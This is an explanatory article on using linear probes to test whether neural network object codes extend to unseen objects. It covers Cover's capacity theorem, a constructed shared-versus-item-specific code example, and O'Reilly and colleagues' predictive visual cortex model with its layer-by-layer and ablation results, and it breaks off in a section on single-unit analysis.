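# Testing with linear probes whether a neural network's object representations extend to objects it never saw

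## What a linear probe is and what counts as a new object

A linear probe is a simple classifier that researchers train on a neural network's internal activity to find out what that activity reveals about the input. In vision research, they usually probe for a property of an object, such as its identity, shape or colour. Training changes the probe's weights but not the network's. Neuroscientists use the same tool on brain recordings and call it a linear decoder.

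The model in *Deep Predictive Learning* (O'Reilly, Wyatte and Rohrlich, 2017) shows why the choice of test objects matters. This computer model of the visual cortex learned from simple movies of ninety objects. After training, probes could identify the features of those objects from the activity of several of the model's layers. The model might have a shared code, in which a feature has the same effect on the activity whichever object carries it. Or it might have an item-specific code, made up of ninety stored patterns with nothing in common, which the probe had learned to look up one at a time. High accuracy on the ninety objects fits either code. Accuracy on objects left out of training, like the ten that O'Reilly and colleagues held back, can distinguish between them.

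### The probing procedure

A neural network passes its input through a series of layers, each made of many units. Each unit computes a weighted sum of the values from the layer below and applies a fixed nonlinear function to the sum, such as one that turns negative values into zero. The layers between the input and the final output are called hidden layers. For each picture, the list of values of all the units in a hidden layer is the layer's activity vector, $h$. A layer of 500 units therefore maps each picture to a point in a 500-dimensional space, and we can study what the layer represents by studying how these points are arranged.

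To probe a layer, a researcher first freezes the network, so that its weights no longer change, then runs a set of labelled pictures through it and saves the vector $h$ that the chosen layer produces for each. On the saved vectors the researcher fits the function $\mathrm{softmax}(Wh + b)$. Here $W$ holds one row of weights for each possible label and $b$ holds one constant for each. The score for label $c$ is

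$$s_c = w_c \cdot h + b_c,$$

that is, each unit's activity times the matching weight in row $c$, summed, plus the constant. The softmax turns the scores into probabilities that add up to one, $p_c = e^{s_c} / \sum_j e^{s_j}$. Fitting means adjusting $W$ and $b$ until the correct labels receive high probability on the training vectors. The researcher then measures accuracy on pictures kept aside from the fitting, and repeats the whole exercise for the next layer.

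A linear probe is called linear because it separates labels with flat boundaries. It scores label $c$ above label $d$ whenever $(w_c - w_d) \cdot h + (b_c - b_d)$ is positive, and the boundary between them is the flat surface where that expression equals zero. Classes that flat surfaces can divide are linearly separable, and a linear probe measures how close the classes come to being linearly separable in a given layer.

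Alain and Bengio (2016), in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*, named the method and compared the probes to thermometers placed throughout a machine. They applied them to ResNet-50, an image classifier trained to sort photographs into 1,000 classes. A probe at the input got 99% of the held-out photographs wrong. Error was 94% after the first of the network's sixteen blocks, 51% after the thirteenth and 31% after the last, rising slightly only once along the way. Part of this drop in error comes from the measurement, because Alain and Bengio kept the probes small by pooling each channel of a layer over the whole picture, which gave the probe three numbers at the input and 2,048 at the end.

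A later layer cannot contain more information about the picture than the layer that feeds it, so the error falls because the format of the information changes. Alain and Bengio illustrate this with a photograph of a lion printed out as raw computer code, which contains everything about the lion but in a form no person could read quickly. The same reasoning explains why researchers keep the probe simple. Ivanova, Hewitt and Zaslavsky (2021), in *Probing Artificial Neural Networks*, point out that an unrestricted probe could extract from an early layer anything that a later one offers. Neuroscientists call this problem "decoding from the retina", because a powerful enough decoder could name objects from the eye's raw signals, but the decoder itself would be doing the recognising. A linear probe can do much less of this processing, although one with enough weights can still memorise some answers.

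A good score also doesn't show that training put the information there. When Alain and Bengio probed a small, untrained network for handwritten digits, the error still dropped from 8% to 2% across its random layers. Comparing trained networks with random ones has since become common. For example, *Layer-wise Input Recoverability in Deep Neural Networks* (Spiridonov, Rahmansetayesh and Baldi, 2026) measured how much of each layer's input a linear decoder could reconstruct from the layer's output in nine image networks, and subtracted the amount it could reconstruct when the same layer had random weights.

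### Origins in the decoding of brain activity

The idea came to machine learning from neuroscience. Ivanova and colleagues trace it to brain-imaging studies from 2003 and 2005. They date its first uses on artificial networks to 2016, when Alain and Bengio and several other groups adopted it.

In an early brain imaging study, Yukiyasu Kamitani and Frank Tong tried to tell which orientation a person was viewing from a scan of the primary visual cortex. Cells there prefer particular orientations, but a scanner measures only small blocks of tissue, and a typical block holds something like 40,000 cells with mixed preferences. Researchers had therefore assumed that every block would respond equally to every orientation. *Is neuroimaging measuring information in the brain?* recounts that Kamitani and Tong noticed some blocks responded slightly more to certain orientations. Individual blocks were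 not necessarily informative, but a linear classifier could recover the orientation from a weighted sum of them all.

Hung, Kreiman and colleagues (2005), in *Fast Readout of Object Identity from Macaque Inferior Temporal Cortex*, did the same for whole objects. They recorded from electrodes in the inferior temporal cortex, a late stage of the visual pathway, while two monkeys looked at 77 grey pictures from eight groups such as faces, vehicles and toys. A linear classifier using signals from 256 recording sites picked the right group 94% of the time (12.5% by chance) and the exact picture 72% of the time (1.3% by chance). The classifier was trained on responses to other presentations of the same pictures, so these results show that the cortex responds differently to different pictures, but not what its responses to similar objects have in common.

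### Invariant, systematic, memorised, abstract

Reports of probing experiments use four words for what a network might have learned, and it helps to keep them apart.

A representation of a property is invariant if it stays the same when position, size, viewpoint or lighting changes. For example, if a probe with the same weights detects a mug's handle equally well whether the mug is on the left or the right of the picture, the representation of the handle is invariant to position.

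A representation is systematic when it consists of parts that stay similar in every combination. If a network's code is systematic, a probe trained to detect "red" and "square" using only red circles and blue squares can identify both properties in a red square. Invariance does not guarantee this, because a network could represent each of ninety objects the same way under every shift and rotation and still give each object a code unrelated to the others.

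Memorisation is success on trained objects that relies on a code specific to each object, or on answers stored in the probe. *Exemplar Retrieval Without Overhypothesis Induction* (2026) gives an example from word learning. A probe on a language model's sixth layer recovered the shape that went with each trained noun 99.2% of the time, while the model's own accuracy on novel nouns stayed at chance. Because the novel-noun result comes from the model's output rather than from a probe, it shows that the model failed to extend the pattern, but not how its hidden layers encoded the novel nouns.

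Abstraction means representing a property in a form that holds across objects and contexts. A familiar example from language is that the step from "queen" to "king" should run parallel to the step from "woman" to "man". *How are linear representations learned?* (Yang, Saxe and Latham, 2026) measures abstraction by comparing such steps. Subtracting the average activity for red circles from the average for red squares gives a vector that points from "circle" to "square" among red objects, and the same subtraction for blue objects gives a second vector. The abstraction of shape is the cosine of the angle between the two vectors, which is 1 when they point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. The more nearly parallel the vectors are, the better a shape probe fitted on red objects will tend to do on blue ones.

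### Four grades of novelty

"It works on new objects" can describe tests of very different difficulty. The easiest uses a new view of a known object. Hung and colleagues fitted their classifier to responses to the 77 pictures at one size in the centre of gaze, then tested it on the same pictures at half the size, at double the size, and shifted sideways by two or four degrees of visual angle. Accuracy fell by less than 10%. A harder test rotates the object in depth, which reveals new surfaces. *MindSet* (Biscione, Montero and colleagues, 2026) includes this test among thirty image sets drawn from psychology experiments, and offers trained decoders as one of three ways to test networks on them. Success on new views of known objects is evidence of invariance, but the representation could still consist of 77 separate entries, each tolerant of shifts.

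The next kind of new object is an unseen member of a known class, such as a cat that was not among the cats used to fit the probe. Kriegeskorte and Douglas (2018) argue in *Interpreting encoding and decoding models* that to claim a brain region separates cats from dogs, researchers must fit the decoder on some cats and dogs and test it on different ones. New recordings of responses to the same photographs are not enough, because two photographs produce distinct patterns even in the retina, where nobody believes a category "cat" exists. Using more photographs does not fix this if the same ones serve for fitting and testing, because the decoder has one weight for every recording channel and can adapt to a large set of particular pictures.

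The rule sets only a minimum. Kriegeskorte and Douglas caution that a decoder that passes may be relying on the shape of the ears or of the eyes, and that finding out which requires further experiments, for instance with artificial pictures that contain some of those features and lack others. A middling score from a brain is also hard to interpret, because the errors may come from noisy recordings or from a code that flat boundaries cannot divide. This is less of a problem with an artificial network, where a researcher can record every unit exactly.

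A new combination of known parts is a different kind of test. O'Reilly and colleagues built each object from a central column and a pair of flanking columns. Ten patterns for the centre and ten others for the flanks gave a hundred possible objects, and the model trained on ninety of them. Each pattern therefore appeared in nine trained objects on average. Only the pairing is new in a withheld object, so unfamiliar parts cannot explain a failure, and a success is direct evidence that the code is systematic.

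When the new object belongs to a new class, even its parts may be unfamiliar. For example, a probe fitted on aeroplanes and chairs might be tested on cars and tables. This is in principle the most demanding grade, but the order is only rough, because a class that closely resembles a trained one (vans after cars, say) could be easier than an unusual combination of familiar parts.

For each of these grades, we also need to specify whether the object is new to the network, to the probe, or to both. Hung and colleagues tested two of these cases. In one analysis, they fitted the classifier on 70% of the pictures and tested whether it could put the other 30% into the right groups. Accuracy dropped only slightly. Those pictures were new only to the classifier, since the monkeys had seen each one many thousands of times. In a separate experiment, they showed the monkeys objects the animals had never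 encountered and measured how well each recording site kept its preferences among the objects as position and size changed. An index of this consistency averaged 0.46 for familiar objects and 0.51 for new ones, a difference well within chance over 13 sites. The second result is more informative about the visual system, since it suggests that tolerance to shifts does not have to be learned object by object. But it concerns only single sites. Each recording session needed a different set of new objects, so the researchers could not pool the sites and run the classifier on them.

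### Why a probe cannot name a new identity

Fitting a probe fixes its possible answers. The matrix $W$ has a row for "aeroplane" and a row for "chair", and the two probabilities must add up to one, so the probe labels a picture of a car as an aeroplane or a chair, however well the layer represents cars. Adding an empty row for "car" does not help, because with no cars among the examples, fitting only pushes that row's score down. We therefore cannot learn anything about the network from a probe's score of zero at naming withheld objects.

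Researchers have several fairer ways to test a probe on new objects. They can train it to identify attributes. The probes of O'Reilly and colleagues identified which of ten patterns filled the centre and which of ten filled the flanks, and both sets of labels apply to withheld objects as well as trained ones. Researchers can also train the probe to identify a broader category that the new object shares with old ones, as in the test with unfamiliar cats. Or they can refit the probe on some views of the new objects and test it on other views, so that the objects are new to the network but not to the probe. Success in this last test shows that the network's layer keeps different views of an unfamiliar object together and apart from other objects, which is evidence of invariance. It does not show that the new objects share a code with the trained ones, because the refitted probe can use different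 directions for the new set.

Brain researchers have also avoided the problem by predicting features instead of category names. Horikawa and Kamitani (2015), in *Generic Decoding of Seen and Imagined Objects using Hierarchical Visual Features*, scanned people looking at pictures from 150 categories and fitted linear functions from brain activity to about 1,000 visual features that computer vision models had extracted from the same pictures. For 50 other categories, they predicted the features from brain activity and looked for the closest match among the average feature values of 15,372 categories, so the possible answers were not limited to the categories the decoder was trained on.

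O'Connell, Chun and Kreiman, in *Zero-shot neural decoding of visual categories without prior exemplars*, used a similar method with recordings from monkeys. They fitted a linear map from the monkeys' neurons to the units of an image network, using six of eight object categories, and passed the map's output to classifiers trained to distinguish the categories from the image network's activity. On the two withheld categories, the best versions of the map kept over 80% of the above-chance accuracy of a control map fitted on all eight. Those two categories were new to the map but not to the classifiers, which had been trained on the image network's responses to all eight.

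## A constructed example: two codes that look the same on trained objects

This example uses the hundred objects of O'Reilly and colleagues, each of which pairs one of ten centre patterns with one of ten side patterns. We write $(i, j)$ for the object with centre pattern $i$ and side pattern $j$. We train on ninety objects and withhold the ten whose two numbers match, $(1,1)$ to $(10,10)$, so every pattern appears in nine trained objects. We also suppose that we can design the hidden layer by hand.

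Code A has 100 units, one for each object. The unit for the object on display has activity 1 and all the others have activity 0. Code B has 20 units, ten for the centre patterns and ten for the side patterns, so each object turns on two of them. Both codes give every object a different activity vector. Code B is shared because objects with a pattern in common also have an active unit in common, as $(3,5)$ and $(3,8)$ do with the unit for centre pattern 3. Code A is item-specific because the vectors for these two objects have no more in common than those of any other two.

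### What a probe learns from each code

We fit one probe to identify the centre pattern and another to identify the side pattern. The two problems are symmetric, so we describe only the centre probe.

On code A, the probe can get all ninety trained objects right by giving the unit for $(3,5)$ a large weight in row 3, the unit for $(6,2)$ a large weight in row 6, and so on for the rest. But the unit for $(4,4)$ was zero in every training example. Fitting changes a weight only when its unit is active, so this unit's weights keep their starting values. If those are zero, all ten labels receive the same score when $(4,4)$ appears, and the probe has to guess. It will be right 1 time in 10 for each pattern and 1 time in 100 for both. These figures depend on withholding every pattern equally often. If we had withheld several objects with centre pattern 4 and none with centre pattern 7, the probe's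 constants would favour 7 over 4 and accuracy would drop below chance.

A probe on code B labels all hundred objects correctly if it has a weight of 1 from each centre unit to its own label and zeros elsewhere. Fitting may not find these weights, because side pattern 4 never occurs with centre pattern 4 in training. A probe could fit the trained objects perfectly with a large negative weight from side unit 4 to centre label 4, and then get $(4,4)$ wrong.

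We can check this by following gradient descent, the usual fitting method, from zero weights. Up to a constant factor, the step size, the first step sets the weights to label 4 at 8.1 from centre unit 4 and −0.9 from side unit 4. Object $(4,4)$ then scores 7.2 for label 4 and −0.8 for each of the other labels. The misleading weight from the side unit is small, and every later step widens the gap in favour of the correct label. Accuracy on the withheld objects is 100%.

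The reason is that the activity vectors in code B add up:

$$h(4,4) = h(4,5) + h(6,4) - h(6,5).$$

All three objects on the right of the equation are in the training set, so their scores determine the score of the withheld object. No such equation holds in code A. The additive structure behind the equation is called linear factorisation, and researchers have also looked for it in pretrained image models.

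Inspecting single units would not reliably distinguish the two kinds of code. Suppose a layer has one unit per object, but each unit also responds at half strength to objects that share one of its object's patterns. Even if the unit for $(4,4)$ is silent, that object activates nine units for trained objects with centre pattern 4, and nine for trained objects with side pattern 4, each with a different centre pattern. If each unit contributes to its own object's centre label with a weight of 1, label 4 scores 4.5 and every other label scores 0.5. This is a shared code because the units' responses overlap, even though each unit responds most strongly to one object.

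### Joining the codes

Placing the two codes side by side gives a layer of 120 units that stores every object individually and also marks the patterns that objects share. We fit the probe by least squares, choosing the smallest weights that give each trained object a score of exactly 1 for its correct label and 0 for the others. For a withheld object, the correct label then scores 17/19, or about 0.89, and each wrong label scores 1/171, or about 0.006, so the probe still labels every withheld object correctly.

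The missing 2/19 comes from the item-specific half of the layer. Fitting spreads the weight over all the units that help on trained objects, so a withheld object's own unit receives none. If we make the object units ten times as active, about 91% of a trained object's correct score comes from its own unit. A withheld object's correct label drops to 0.08 and the wrong ones score 0.008, but accuracy on withheld objects is still 100%. Passing the test therefore proves that the layer contains a shared code, but not that the network has memorised nothing. With some noise in the layer, a gap this small would lead to errors, so the scores are worth reporting as well as the accuracy.

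*When does compositional structure yield compositional generalization?* (Lippl and Stachenfeld, 2024) proved a general version of this result. It applies to any fixed representation in which the similarity of two objects depends only on how many parts they share, as in the joined code. For a trained pair, a linear readout has the form $f_1(i) + f_2(j) + f_{12}(i,j)$, where the last term is specific to that pair. For a novel pair, the readout is only $f_1(i) + f_2(j)$. The paper calls the resulting distortion a "memorization leak". It also proved that in very deep networks with random weights and a common type of unit, only the pair-specific part remains, so the network becomes a look-up table like code A.

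Trained networks seem to lie between the extremes. Lippl and Stachenfeld trained convolutional networks, which apply the same filters across the picture, on images of two handwritten digits. Each digit had a hidden value, and the network had to output the sum. On unseen pairs, the outputs rose with the true sums but were too small by a roughly constant factor, as the theory predicts. The outputs shrank less when the network had trained on more combinations. They also shrank less when the digits were further apart, which made the hidden representation less specific to the pair.

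The formula for novel pairs also limits which properties we can use in the test. Because it adds one term per part, it cannot express a property that depends on the combination, such as whether the centre and side patterns belong to the same family. A linear probe for that property could fail on novel objects even if the layer codes both patterns perfectly.

### Cover's count of what a linear probe can memorise

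We can't learn anything about code A from the probe's perfect score on the ninety trained objects, because the probe would have fitted any other labels just as well. Cover (1965), in *Geometrical and Statistical Properties of Systems of Linear Inequalities*, worked out how often a boundary can fit arbitrary labels and showed that one with $d$ adjustable weights has a natural capacity of $2d$ patterns.

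The underlying theorem concerns $P$ points in $N$ dimensions, each with one of two labels, which makes $2^P$ possible labellings. The points must be in general position, meaning that every subset of $N$ or fewer is linearly independent. Randomly scattered points almost always meet this condition. The share of labellings that a flat boundary through the origin can realise is then

$$f(P,N) = 2^{1-P}\sum_{k=0}^{N-1}\binom{P-1}{k}.$$

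Orhan (2014), in *Cover's Function Counting Theorem (1965)*, gives a short proof that adds the points one at a time. Let $C(P,N)$ be the number of realisable labellings, and take one of them. If some boundary that produces it passes through the new point, then a slight tilt either way gives the new point either label, so the old labelling yields two new ones. Otherwise it yields one. Forcing the boundary through a given point removes one dimension of freedom, so $C(P,N-1)$ labellings are of the kind that double. Hence

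$$C(P+1,N) = C(P,N) + C(P,N-1),$$

and starting from $C(1,N) = 2$, this recursion leads to the formula. Three points in a plane, for example, allow 6 of their 8 labellings, and four points allow 8 of 16.

Our example has one vector per object, so $P = 90$. A typical two-way question is whether the object has centre pattern 3. At $N = 45$, the sum contains the first half of a symmetrical row of 90 binomial coefficients, so a linear boundary can realise exactly half of all labellings. At $N = 90$ it can realise all of them. The fraction rises steeply, from about 3% at $N = 36$ to about 97% at $N = 54$. Farrell, Bordelon and colleagues (2021) point out in *Capacity of Group-invariant Linear Readouts from Equivariant Representations* that a probe's constant term counts as one more dimension. This moves the two thresholds to layers of 44 and 89 units.

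The ninety trained vectors of code A are linearly independent, so a linear probe can fit any labelling of them. Code B's vectors span only 19 dimensions and are not in general position, because they obey equations like the one for $h(4,4)$. Häberle and Bölcskei (2026), in *Function-Counting Theory for Low-Dimensional Data Structures*, proved that points with such dependencies allow fewer labellings than Cover's formula gives for the dimension they span. For code B, this means a linear probe can fit fewer than one in 100 million of the possible labellings. So reading the centre patterns from ninety objects in a 19-dimensional code is evidence about the code. But we can rarely use this argument on an actual network. In the joined code, even a faint trace of each individual object makes the ninety vectors independent, so a probe can fit any labels.

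The same counting shows that a good fit often leaves the answer for a new point undetermined. Cover (1964), in *Classification and Generalization Capabilities of Linear Threshold Units*, calls a new point ambiguous if two boundaries that fit the training labels put it in different classes. With 90 random points in 45 dimensions, a new point is ambiguous for 83% of the labellings that a boundary can fit, and with 90 points in more than 90 dimensions, it always is. Cover derived the result for arbitrary labels, and real categories have more structure. Still, the probe's answer for a new object in a wide layer depends on which fitting boundary the training method picks, as it did for $(4,4)$ in code B.

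### Many views of each object

The counts change if we show each object in many positions or from many angles. Each view has its own activity vector, and the probe must give all of an object's vectors the same label. This is a harder task, so success on trained objects is more informative.

Rotondo, Cosentino Lagomarsino and Gherardi (2019), in *Counting the learnable functions of structured data*, extended Cover's method to groups of $k$ points that must share a label. If the $k$ views of an object are as unrelated as random vectors, the number of objects at which half the labellings are realisable in $N$ dimensions falls from $2N$ to $2N/k$. For ninety objects, reaching that halfway point takes 45 dimensions with one view of each and 1,620 with 36 unrelated views of each. If all the views of an object produce the same vector, it still takes only 45. A probe on a layer of 500 units could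 fit any labels for ninety single pictures, but almost no labelling of ninety objects with 36 unrelated views each. If the probe succeeds with 36 views, the layer probably represents the views of each object with something in common.

Farrell and colleagues solved a more realistic case than random vectors, in which an object's views come from regular transformations such as shifts. They proved that a flat boundary can separate all the views exactly when one can separate the averages of each object's views. Only the dimensions that no shift changes count towards $N$. For example, a convolutional layer with 32 filters at 100 positions has 3,200 units, enough to fit any labels for ninety single pictures. If objects that leave the picture on one side re-enter on the other, averaging over all shifts leaves one number per filter. $N$ is then 32, and the boundary can realise only about 3 in 1,000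 of the possible labellings of ninety objects.

*Neural population geometry* (Chung and Abbott, 2021) describes the responses to different views of one object as a cloud of points, which neuroscientists call an object manifold. Linear boundaries can separate more objects when the clouds are small or extend in few directions. But an item-specific code can also be invariant to view. If each unit in code A responds equally to every view of its object, the cloud shrinks to a single point, and the probe reads the trained objects perfectly but still fails on the withheld ones.

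### Objects new to the network, the probe or both

An object can be in the network's training set, the probe's, both, or neither, which gives four cases to test. The table shows what a failure most likely means in each case. If the probe was trained on an object, the test uses other views of that object.

| | Probe trained on the object | Probe not trained on the object |
|---|---|---|
| Network trained on the object | The layer lacks the property, or represents it in a form that flat boundaries cannot divide | The layer codes the property differently in this object than in the probe's training objects |
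| Network not trained on the object | The layer does not represent the property in unfamiliar objects, or not in a linearly separable form | The layer lacks the property in new objects, or codes it differently there |

To fill the top right cell, we train the network on all hundred objects, fit the probe on ninety, and test it on the other ten. Code A fails this test even though the network has learned every object, so the failure cannot be due to unfamiliar objects. This is therefore the cleanest test of how the code is organised. A success is less informative about learning, because the network may have needed practice with each object to place it correctly in the shared code.

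Kriegeskorte and Douglas's rule for brain decoders, to test them on different cats and dogs from those used to fit them, covers only the probe's data. Experimenters have much less control over what a volunteer has seen before the experiment.

For the bottom left cell, we train the network on ninety objects and fit the probe on some views of the other ten. Our version of code A has a separate unit for each withheld object, which is a generous assumption. A network that learns one unit per object might have none for objects it wasn't trained on, in which case the layer wouldn't respond to any of the ten and no probe could tell them apart.

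A failure at the bottom right has the most possible causes, but comparing it with the neighbouring cells can narrow them down. If the probe succeeds after we refit it on some views of the new objects, the layer contains their properties in a different form. If it still fails, a linear probe cannot find those properties there. We can also retrain the network on all hundred objects while still fitting the probe on only ninety. If the probe then succeeds on the other ten, this suggests that the network can use a shared code for them, but only after training on them.

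### Whether the training data can answer the question

The network's training data must contain enough information to determine the correct answer for each novel object. Otherwise, none of these failures is evidence against the network. If we had withheld all ten objects with centre pattern 4, neither the network nor the probe would have been trained on that pattern, and zero accuracy would result from our choice of data.

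Geiger, Karttunen and colleagues (2019) defined this requirement formally in *Posing Fair Generalization Tasks for Natural Language Inference*. They split a task into steps and imagine a simple baseline learner that memorises the output of each step for every input it meets. A training set is fair if this learner would answer every test item correctly. In their small logic example, four of eight sentences are enough for training because they show each logical operator acting on every combination of true and false. For our objects, the steps are identifying the centre pattern and identifying the side pattern, so a training set is fair if every pattern occurs in it at least once. Ten well-chosen objects could meet this condition, and our ninety meet it easily.

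Standard networks failed to generalise even on the fair datasets of sentence pairs that Geiger and colleagues built. Only models designed around the structure of the task did well, and even those made mistakes. However, the baseline learner receives the correct decomposition of the task and a label for every step, and they say that any network compared with it should get the same labels. A network trained only to give each object its own name gets no labels for the patterns, and code A solves its task completely. If the network fails on withheld objects, this shows that its training did not produce a shared code, but not that its architecture is incapable of one.

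Researchers also disagree about how strict the condition should be. *Type Diversity Enables Transformers to Generalise Compositionally* (2026) argues that Geiger and colleagues introduce their property as sufficient for fairness but then treat it as necessary. Under the strict reading, testing a model on a phrase such as "on the table" attached to the subject of a sentence is unfair if the phrase was attached only to grammatical objects in training. The paper suggests using human performance as a guide to what we can reasonably expect. Our hundred objects pass on either reading because all their parts occur in training, but for an object from a new class with unfamiliar parts, the choice of standard can determine whether a failure counts against the network.

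## A model of visual cortex tested on ten objects it had not seen

The hundred objects in the constructed example come from an experiment in which the network learned its own hidden code. O'Reilly and colleagues built the network, called the What-Where-Integration model, to explain how infants could learn to recognise objects just by watching. Its layers represent areas of the primate visual cortex, and separate groups of layers handle what an object is, where it is, and how the two combine. In one layer, V3, the probe identified most of the trained objects but did much worse on novel ones.

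### Learning from the next frame

The films play on a grid of 8 by 8 cells, and each cell has 16 features that can be on or off. An object fills a block of 3 by 3 cells, with one pattern of features in the central column and another in the two side columns. Each pattern turns on four features and shares at most two of them with any other pattern. The block can occupy 36 positions on the grid.

Each scene has four frames, each representing a tenth of a second. The same object stays in view throughout and either moves at a constant speed or stands still. Between the second and third frames, the simulated eye jumps, which shifts the whole picture. The network receives the direction and size of the jump in advance. The first frame is unpredictable because the program picks a new object at random for every scene. The object, its motion and the jump determine the other three frames.

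The network's only task is to predict the next frame. It produces the prediction on a layer that stands for the pulvinar, a part of the thalamus, and the actual frame then replaces the prediction on the same layer. The resulting change in activity spreads through the network, and each connection changes roughly in proportion to

$$x^{+}y^{+} - x^{-}y^{-},$$

where $x$ and $y$ are the activities of the units at its two ends, the minus sign marks the prediction and the plus sign marks the outcome. This rule approximates backpropagation, the standard way of training deep networks. The network receives no object labels at any point.

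After 1,000 rounds of 512 frames, the cosine between predicted and actual frames (1 for a perfect match) was about 0.96 for trained objects and 0.93 for the ten withheld ones. The score on the withheld objects is good, but it is little evidence of how the network represents them. A network could predict frames fairly well by moving each patch of the picture to its new place, without representing the object as a whole.

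The input goes first to V2, the largest layer, and then along two branches. One runs through V4 to TEO and corresponds to the brain's "what" pathway. The other runs through V3 to MT and combines features with locations. Another area, LIP, handles only location, using a version of the picture that shows only which cells the object occupies. O'Reilly and colleagues train LIP before the rest of the network. Most layers also send signals back to lower ones.

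The objects are hard to identify because two different objects in the same place look more alike in the input than one object in two places. At any single position, however, the input already has the additive structure of code B, since the centre and side patterns occupy separate cells. If every object stayed in one place, a linear probe on the raw picture could read the novel combinations. Movement prevents this because a cell that holds part of the centre in one frame may hold part of a side in the next. The ten novel objects therefore test whether a layer keeps the two patterns separate across all 36 positions.

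### The probes and what they had seen

Each probe read the centre and side patterns through a single layer of weights. Signals ran only from the network to the probes, so the probes could not affect what the network learned.

Unlike standard probes, these learned while the network was still changing rather than after it was frozen, and O'Reilly and colleagues plotted their accuracy over the whole course of training. The probes also used the network's own learning rule instead of fitting a softmax. In this type of network, weights lie between 0 and 1, and inhibition shared across a layer allows only the most strongly driven units to stay active. Because the inhibition is the same for all competing labels, the label with the largest weighted sum still wins, and the boundaries between labels are still flat.

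It is less clear whether the withheld objects were new to the probes as well as to the network. O'Reilly and colleagues write that they trained the model on ninety objects and reserved ten for testing, which they call untrained, but they do not separately say which objects the probes were trained on. Their appendix gives the learning equations and the size and inputs of every layer in the network, but does not describe the probes. Most likely the probes learned only from the ninety objects, because they trained during the same run as the network, and the withheld objects seem to have appeared only in the test passes every five rounds. The V3 result also fits this reading, since a probe trained on all hundred objects should not have done so much worse on those ten.

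If so, the objects were new to both the network and the probe, so a failure could have more causes than if they were new to only one.

### Accuracy layer by layer

The table summarises the results. The unit counts are for the main layer of each area.

| Layer | Units | Trained objects | Novel objects |
|---|---|---|---|
| V2 | 6,400 | Lowest of the five | Lowest of the five |
| V3 | 1,600 | Much better than V2 | Modestly better than V2 |
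| MT | 100 | Worse than V3, slightly better than V2 | Worse than V3, slightly better than V2 |
| V4 | 1,600 | Between V3 and TEO | Between V3 and TEO |
| TEO | 1,024 | About 95% correct | About 70% correct |

Guessing would get both patterns right 1% of the time. O'Reilly and colleagues do not say whether the 70% counts objects with both patterns right or averages over the two patterns. If it counts objects with both right, and errors on the two patterns are independent, the probe identified each pattern about 84% of the time. They say the error on TEO was roughly half the error on V3. If that ratio holds for both sets of objects, the V3 probe got about 10% of the trained objects and about 60% of the novel ones wrong.

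From this they conclude that accuracy on trained objects shows only that a single layer of weights can somehow extract the information, not that V3 has compact or invariant representations of those objects. They regard accuracy on the novel objects as the best measure of how systematic a layer's code is.

The counting results from the previous section support them. If V3 responded to each of an object's 36 positions with an unrelated pattern, a linear boundary would need 1,620 dimensions to fit half of all labellings of the ninety objects, and V3 has 1,600 units. A probe on V3 could therefore fit many labellings by memorising, even if it had to classify every object in every position.

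This capacity is only an upper limit, and a probe may do worse in practice. V2 has 6,400 units, enough in principle to fit any labels for all 3,240 combinations of object and position, yet the probe on V2 did badly even on trained objects. One reason may be that the network's activity also depends on earlier frames, so each combination produces many different vectors. Another may be that the learning rule fails to find weights that would work.

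O'Reilly and colleagues interpret the drop in accuracy from V3 to MT as a sign that MT specialises in combining features with locations, while TEO represents the objects themselves. But MT has a sixteenth as many units as V3, so a probe on MT has far fewer weights, and this difference in size alone could explain some of the drop. The researchers also note that a larger MT took over some of the object coding and interfered with learning in TEO. Size cannot explain TEO's advantage over V3, because TEO is smaller than V3.

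For MT, V4 and TEO, the cosine between the decoded and true positions was about 0.995 on novel objects, slightly higher than on trained ones. The drop in accuracy on novel objects was therefore specific to decoding patterns. TEO must also retain information about position while representing identity. Its code is invariant in the sense that one set of weights detects a pattern in many positions, while other weights on the same units decode the position.

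### Changing the network or its training

O'Reilly and colleagues retrained the network under many altered conditions. Several of these conditions changed its accuracy on novel objects without a matching change in its accuracy on trained objects or in the quality of its predictions, so none of the three measures can be used in place of another.

They first removed the higher layers. When only V2 remained above the input, predictions stayed poor throughout training, with cosines between 0.3 and 0.4. Adding V3 improved them greatly, but they were noticeably worse for novel objects than for trained ones. The patterns were also harder to decode from V3 in this small network than in the full one. Since V3 sits in the same place in both networks, its better code in the full network must come from signals that higher layers send back to it during learning.

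Removing TEO alone made predictions slightly worse, especially for novel objects. This suggests that the network uses what TEO represents, which decoding alone cannot show. Removing TEO also made objects easier to decode from MT, although MT stayed the same size. The amount of object information in MT therefore depends partly on what the other layers learn, which supports the idea that MT and TEO divide the work. Removing MT provided weaker evidence, because it badly damaged the object code in TEO in earlier versions of the model but had only small effects in the final one.

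When O'Reilly and colleagues skipped the early training of LIP, accuracy on TEO fell, particularly for the novel objects, and so did the accuracy of the predictions for those objects. This is surprising because LIP does most of its learning in about ten rounds, and so might catch up quickly when all the layers train together. They attribute the drop to errors about location, which an untrained LIP leaves in the signal that trains TEO. Once LIP can predict where the object will be, the remaining errors mostly concern the object's features.

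Training layer by layer from the bottom up, a common way to train deep networks at the time, also damaged the object code in TEO. O'Reilly and colleagues started the full network with weights from smaller networks that had only V2, or only V2 and V3. Starting with the V2 and V3 weights did more damage, even though the smaller network with V3 had predicted much better than the one without it. They suggest that its weights had already mixed features with locations in a way that later learning could not undo. Both versions of the full network still predicted the next frame very accurately despite their poor object codes in TEO, and the one that started from V2 alone did slightly better than the standard model.

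The most informative change for interpreting probes was cutting the prediction signal from the pulvinar layer to the higher layers. When O'Reilly and colleagues cut it to both V4 and TEO, the probes could no longer decode the patterns from either layer at all. When they cut it to TEO only, the error on trained objects doubled, from about 5% to about 10%, but accuracy on novel objects did not change. A single measure of how well TEO codes objects could not account for both results. One explanation is that the direct signal helps TEO store details of individual objects, which improves accuracy on the trained ones, while the shared part of its code depends on signals arriving through V4. O'Reilly and colleagues call the result surprising and do not offer this explanation. With only ten novel objects, a small effect on them could easily have gone unnoticed.

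In the standard model, V4 and TEO receive a copy of activity from the previous frame. Without this memory, the accuracy of the TEO probe dropped sharply, most of all on novel objects. An object keeps its patterns for a whole scene while its position changes, so a layer that carries information from one frame to the next can learn which features stay the same. This helps to explain why the code tolerates changes of position. Different objects may share the code because of the task. The side columns of an object look the same whatever its centre, so what the network learns about predicting a side pattern in one object is useful in nine or so others. Training a network only to name the objects would not encourage this sharing.

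### Evidence from single units

O'Reilly and colleagues also examined what the individual units in TEO and MT respond to. For each unit $u$ they computed a weighted average over many frames,

$$R_u = \frac{\sum_t a_u(t)\,z(t)}{\sum_t a_u(t)},$$

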